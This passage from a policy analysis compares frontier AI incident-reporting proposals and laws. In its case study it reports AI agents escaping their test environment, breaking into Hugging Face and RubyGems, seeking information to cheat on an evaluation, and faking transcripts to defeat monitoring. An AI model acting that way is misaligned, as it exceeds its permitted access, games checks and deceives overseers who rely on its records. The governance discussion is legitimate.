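A duty to disclose test results might also lead developers to test less. Kolt and colleagues raise this problem but do not answer it directly. A safe harbor would help a little, but bad results could still bring embarrassment or restrictions. The natural solution is to require the tests as well as the results, so that a company gains nothing by not testing. That would take regulators well beyond reporting, because somebody would have to decide which tests are good enough.

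Companies may also hesitate to join because their competitors might not. Under the deposit scheme, each developer would pay in advance and get the money back gradually as long as it took part in good faith. The idea is reasonable but unfinished, because the paper doesn't specify the size of the deposit or who would judge good faith. A deposit large enough to matter to Google could keep a small developer out.

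In the United States, developers could also object that a reporting duty is compelled speech, which the First Amendment limits. Courts let governments require some factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising, but are more suspicious of demands for a company's opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the Constitution by requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech and disinformation. By that reasoning, a state could more safely ask for the date of an incident than for a company's view of whether its model tends to manipulate people. The California reports were also meant for publication, so a confidential report to a safety agency may be easier to defend. "Responsible Reporting" does not discuss this problem, although its framework asks for both facts and judgments.

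### Leaks, false reports and unprepared governments

The framework sorts information largely by commercial sensitivity. Oddly, this means that the list of hardware used in training goes only to government, while evidence that a model can help someone synthesise a pathogen also goes to participating rivals and outside experts. Kolt and colleagues recognise that criminals could intercept a report or that a recipient could misuse one. They recommend strict security and would let companies withhold dangerous details from some agencies. They should let companies withhold such details from rivals and experts too, because a rival needs to know how a user got round the safeguards but rarely needs the instructions for making the pathogen.

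"Responsible Reporting" proposes legal sanctions to deter negligent or deliberate errors in reports, and approved independent auditors to help detect them. Guha and colleagues give reasons to doubt that sanctions are enough. US law requires sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, and late reports can incur penalties of thousands of dollars a day. Almost 55% of the trials in one sample still broke the rules, and officials had avoided punishing anyone. Auditors are the better of the two safeguards, provided that developers do not choose friendly ones.

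Kolt and colleagues say governments need to develop a new ability to use such reports, and hope that a reporting law would come with funding. This describes what the proposal needs to succeed more than how governments would achieve it. Guha and colleagues note that an agency needs expertise even to know what to ask for. The US government struggled to report on its own use of AI. After a 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish lists of their AI systems, at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. Customs and Border Protection initially left out its facial recognition system.

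Some information may not exist in a reliable form. Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can predict the effects of their systems or fully explain how a model reaches its answers. This makes the "anticipated applications" and signs of "power-seeking" in Kolt and colleagues' list less dependable than records of past events. Paperwork for every release could also delay updates that fix faults, and it would burden small companies most.

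Even so, Guha and colleagues recommend both mandatory and voluntary reporting of adverse events, which they think could help government learn about new risks without needing much technical capacity. Their objections therefore apply mostly to the broader parts of the framework, such as detailed accounts of training, and much less to incident reports.

### Usage data and the people behind it

Under Kolt and colleagues' framework, government receives both incident reports and usage statistics, so it could compare the number of reported incidents with the amount of use. The independent experts who advise government could not, because they receive only the incident reports. For example, ten reported cases of harmful medical advice would be alarming among 10,000 medical conversations, a rate of one in a thousand, but among ten million conversations the rate would be one in a million.

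Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, make the fuller case for usage data. They want governments to link three kinds of information: which industries and companies adopt a model, how people use the applications built on it, and what incidents and wider effects follow. If many employers screened CVs with the same few systems, for example, a bias in one could shut the same applicants out of jobs across many companies. No single employer would see that pattern. The group lists data that governments could start by requesting:

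| Data | What it could show | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of use | How widely AI is spreading | Coarse, and a survey may be enough |
| Use by industry | Over-reliance on AI in critical sectors | Shows competitors where the market has gaps |
| Use by region | Links between AI use and local economies | Shows competitors where the market has gaps |
| Time the service is unavailable | Harm from outages | Companies already compete on reliability |
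| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or CV screening | Which uses regulators should examine first | Shows competitors where the market has gaps |
| Use of tools such as web browsers | How far AI could act on its own | May reveal proprietary information |
| Anonymised chat logs, shared with consent | Flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy; people who agree to share may not be typical |
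| Refused requests and closed accounts | The scale of misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies may look less hard for misuse; attackers may learn from the figures |
| Incident reports | Failures that could happen again | Cost, and difficulty in defining an incident |

Most items on the list are aggregate statistics, which show how many people did something but not who they were. Chat logs can reveal who someone is, because people type medical problems, workplace secrets and other personal details into chatbots, and removing a name does not always hide the writer. Stein and colleagues would require consent or privacy-preserving analysis and let as few employees as possible see personal data.

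The two kinds of data are not completely separate, because someone or some program has to examine the conversations to count how many requests concern therapy. Companies already scan usage for signs of misuse, mostly automatically, so they could do the counting and send government only the totals. Payment companies similarly send aggregated data to Britain's Office for National Statistics. A total can still reveal a single organization's usage, as a regional figure for hospitals would if only one hospital in the region used the service.

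Investigating an incident may require the user's actual conversation, but "Responsible Reporting" leaves a serious gap on user privacy. It proposes reporting violations of a company's usage policies to rival companies and outside experts as well as to government, yet it does not include user privacy in its list of challenges. It mentions logs of real incidents only as commercial information that competitors might exploit. Its anonymous reports would hide the developer's name, but it proposes no similar rule for users. A reporting law could close most of this gap by keeping users' identities out of routine reports and requiring a legal order to obtain them.

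Developers also lack much of this data. A company that builds an application on someone else's model knows more about its users than the model's developer does, and it may have promised them confidentiality. With open-weight models, many small operators may each hold a fraction of the data.

### What companies share voluntarily

Companies have voluntarily adopted parts of this framework. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum limits how recipients may use the information, and designed the system to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols.

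The Frontier Model Forum's exchange resembles the one between developers that Kolt and colleagues proposed, but it does not include governments. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), only Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had shared information so far, and the Forum was still exploring how to include governments. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements but does not describe them. It also argues that taking part should not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. That is probably true, but without such a duty, six competitors could know about a dangerous flaw before any regulator did.

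The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, reviewed companies' promises to government in November 2025 and found that they varied. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the second level of its safety standards requires. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share information about a model that posed a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI or Meta. Some companies published information about misuse, such as Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and OpenAI's descriptions of operations it had disrupted.

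Since then, the US government has mostly sought access to the models themselves. On 5 May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let officials test models before and after release, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert. An executive order in June invited developers to give the government access for a 30-day review, and called for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share information about vulnerabilities (Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026)). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the order provides for nondisclosure and intellectual property protection.

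Direct testing is a good check on misreporting because officials do not have to rely on the company's account of what a model can do. But it cannot replace usage data, because it does not show what the public does with the model.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls. Duball reports that the accord has no enforcement mechanism. The companies later agreed to hire external auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also promised a timetable for technical controls, minimum standards for those controls and a board-level review. None of these five commitments requires a company to report to the government.

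## Which incidents must be reported: the proposals, the laws and the Hugging Face break-in

The three papers define incidents quite differently. The laws passed since mostly define them more narrowly than the two later papers do.

Anderljung and colleagues' phrase "accidents above a certain level of severity" doesn't specify the level, which could be one injury or a thousand deaths. Read literally, "accident" also excludes deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to design a pathogen, and the discovery of a dangerous capability, such as a tester finding that a model could help someone design one.

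O'Brien and colleagues' broader working definition covers dangerous behaviour, use or outcomes of a deployed model, or significant potential for any of these. It therefore includes misuse and close calls, but excludes incidents that occur before deployment.

Kolt and colleagues have the broadest list, which includes concrete harms, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. A test result can count as evidence even if nothing has gone wrong. If a model told a tester how to grow a dangerous virus, they would want a report whether or not the model was on the market. But they set no minimum severity for near misses, so a company could not easily tell which ones to leave out.

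### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report "critical safety incidents", and the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), and this causes death or bodily injury.
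- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
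- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit does not count.

The report can be very short. It gives the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

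New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the two laws' definition of an incident as essentially that of California's SB 53, with a shorter reporting deadline. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, the California law inspired both.

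The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

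The Commission tries to fix this in its guidelines by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, has similar wording. OpenAI has signed the Code, but courts don't have to follow it or the guidelines.

| Proposal or law | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
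| Anderljung and colleagues | Accidents above an unspecified severity | None given | A supervisory authority | Not mentioned | No |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dangerous behaviour, use or outcomes of a deployed model, or significant potential for them | "Immediately" after confirmation | Government "and/or" industry partners | Yes, if the potential is significant | No |
| Kolt and colleagues | Harms, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities | Left open | Government, participating developers and independent experts | Yes | Yes, to government only |
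| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | Only some cases of deception | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | An office of the Department of Financial Services | As in California | No |
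| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | The state emergency management agency administers the law | As in California | No |
| EU AI Act, with guidelines and code | Four kinds of serious harm; the guidelines and code add serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | Unclear | No |

The New York and Illinois authorities in the table come from a summary by the consultancy KPMG. None of the laws' incident duties covers usage data. The closest requirement in SB 53 is that developers publish a model's intended uses when they release it. This shows what the company expects people to do with the model, but not what they do or how often.

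There is very little federal law on incident reporting. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety-test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the House of Representatives, would create federal duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and would override the three state laws on those subjects. Critics point out that the bill doesn't tie the override to the new duties, so if a court struck down the duties, the states' rules could stay blocked with no federal duties to replace them.

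### Testing the definitions on the break-in

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Herbosch, roughly 1,200 agents were involved, and 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

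Kolt and colleagues' framework would easily cover the Hugging Face break-in. The agents harmed an outside company and showed a dangerous capability, and the paper's cybersecurity appendix lists unauthorised network access by a system among the things to report. Other developers in the scheme would also have heard about the break-in. The warning could have been useful to them, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Under Anderljung and colleagues' wording, whether the break-in would have to be reported depends entirely on a severity level that nobody has set.

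Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold. It clearly fell outside three of the four categories, because nobody died or was injured, and without casualties the catastrophic category requires more than $1 billion in damage.

It is less clear whether the fourth category applies. Some of the agents faked their transcripts, the records of their actions, which seems very close to deceiving the developer to defeat its monitoring. The evaluation tested hacking rather than deception, so the exemption for deliberately elicited deception may not apply. The behaviour must also have shown "materially increased catastrophic risk", and LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* (2026) that no developer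 can judge this with confidence. LawAI also notes that it is unclear from public data whether the main model used enough computation in training to count as a "frontier model". If it did not, SB 53 would not have required a report, however much damage the model caused.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but EU law may not have required it to. The only category of harm that plausibly fits is serious harm to property, which lawyers usually take to mean physical objects. A duty to report therefore depends on the Commission's non-binding guidelines. These give "(self-)exfiltration" of a model as an example of a breach, and Herbosch reads "self" as a sign that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. This reading is reasonable, but a bracketed prefix is weak support for a duty to report.

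The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the case as the first real test of the rules.

OpenAI reported one attack by its agents but not another under the same law, which suggests how much the uncertainty matters. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on this attack, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026).

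### Harm from models that nobody has released

The break-in fits "Deployment Corrections" least well, because that paper is about deployed models. The agents' behaviour was plainly dangerous, but OpenAI says it never intended to release the internal model behind most of the attack. The agents also included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. A rule limited to deployed models would therefore have covered part of the attack because of an unrelated product launch.

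The EU has a similar problem, because its Act applies to models on the EU market. Herbosch argues that Sol's involvement brings the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's part. If the internal model had acted alone, the duty to report would have been much more doubtful.

California's SB 53 does better here because its duty to report incidents is not limited to released models, and the developer must state whether internal use was involved. It may not cover a model still in training, which might not yet have passed the computation threshold. In most cases, it also requires a report only after somebody has been hurt. The EU's guidelines cover attacks that injure nobody, but its Act may not apply to the model responsible.

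Anderljung and colleagues had already noted that the line between development and deployment is blurry because companies use models internally before selling them. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which treats frontier AI as a national security matter comparable to nuclear power, still proposed a "post-deployment" regime.

"Post-deployment" is the wrong boundary for reporting, though it is sensible for deployment corrections, since an internal model has no customers to cut off. The break-in would have harmed Hugging Face just as much whether or not the model responsible was on sale. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and SB 53 does not count handing over a model for evaluation as deployment. A better criterion would be whether the model's actions could affect anyone outside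 the company. Evidence of a dangerous capability would still need its own rule, because a test in a sealed laboratory can show that a model is able to explain how to make a pathogen.

### The proposed repairs

In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, proposed strengthening it. The proposal would extend the law to models in training or evaluation, make developers monitor those models for serious incidents, and require better cybersecurity throughout development. The proposal's definition of a serious incident is narrow, however. Constantin reports that it covers conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

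That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in very well, but it will probably miss future incidents of other kinds. It would not cover the theft of OpenAI's own weights, or a model that deceived its developer without attacking anybody else. It might not cover an attack on a power station either, if the attackers shut it down without reading anything confidential.

LawAI proposes a broader list of observable events. Developers would have to report any cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, evasion of the company's controls by a model, break-in that reaches unreleased weights, or disruption of critical infrastructure, even if nobody was harmed. The duty would fall on the developer and cover all its foundation models, regardless of computation thresholds or release dates. Developers would also report near misses and other events that they considered important to public safety.

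LawAI's list is easier to apply, because a company can tell whether an agent has left its test environment much more easily than whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased". This partly answers an objection raised before SB 53 passed, when Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called the bill's reporting mandates vague and burdensome, according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). The near-miss rule is less exact because it relies on the developer's opinion of what is important, and a company with something to hide may judge a near miss unimportant.

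A longer list of reportable incidents would not help with incidents that the developer never notices. The RubyGems attack in May and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June both became known after the Hugging Face break-in. Even a very broad reporting duty would have given no early warning if OpenAI did not yet know about them. LawAI would therefore require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. After OpenAI learned of the Australian breach, it took a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

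*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), focuses more on what happens after a report. OpenAI published its own account of the Hugging Face break-in and let outsiders investigate. Kara says voluntary investigations like these produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. SB 53 is weaker still because it doesn't let the state demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up report.

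Kara wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, better ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it, and checks that companies make the fixes they promise. He also proposes piloting safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. LawAI's proposal would let California compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved and send confidential warnings to other developers with the same vulnerability. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, recommended an independent investigation agency in 2024, before the break-in, alongside mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting.

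The case for an outside investigator is strong, because a company that examines its own accident chooses which questions to ask. But it is hard to find people who understand these systems and do not depend on the companies that build them.

California may adopt some of these ideas. After the rogue AI incidents, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations, which are not yet law. They include wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

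### How low should the threshold be?

Cost is the usual argument for a high threshold, but it is a weak objection to reporting, because a company that already knows about a break-in can fill in California's form in an afternoon. It is a fair worry about the monitoring and security that OpenAI wants to make compulsory. OpenAI says its new safeguards for training and evaluation have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". One chief executive, Darren Kimura, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors may be less able to absorb such costs, so a stronger law could protect OpenAI's lead.

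Noise is a more serious problem, and the government would have to deal with most of it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and every blocked attempt to leave the test environment during a hacking test could be a near miss. If 1,200 agents each made one attempt, a single evaluation would produce 1,200 near misses, and an official who received each one separately would soon stop reading them. Singer and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices California has to make early.

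A high threshold has a worse fault, at least for catastrophic risks, which is that authorities will already know about most reported incidents from the news if the rule covers only those with 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. SB 53's own findings say that reporting should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". Adverse event systems in medicine have long collected near misses as well as injuries. Near misses are valuable because they show how a safeguard failed while there is still time to fix it.

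There is a reasonable case for leaving part of the definition of a reportable incident flexible. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, supports mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. LawAI would let California's emergency office add new categories of incident by regulation. That seems better than a vague definition, since companies would at least know what is currently on the list.

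The best arrangement is probably a low reporting threshold for a few easily recognised events, such as an agent escaping its test environment or attacking an outside system. Developers could report blocked attempts as periodic totals, with an explanation of any sudden rise, and use a voluntary channel for other incidents. The threshold for an independent investigation should be much higher, because a needless investigation could occupy a company's engineers for weeks, far longer than the morning an official loses to a needless report. Developers would also learn to report as little as possible if the law required an investigation after every report.
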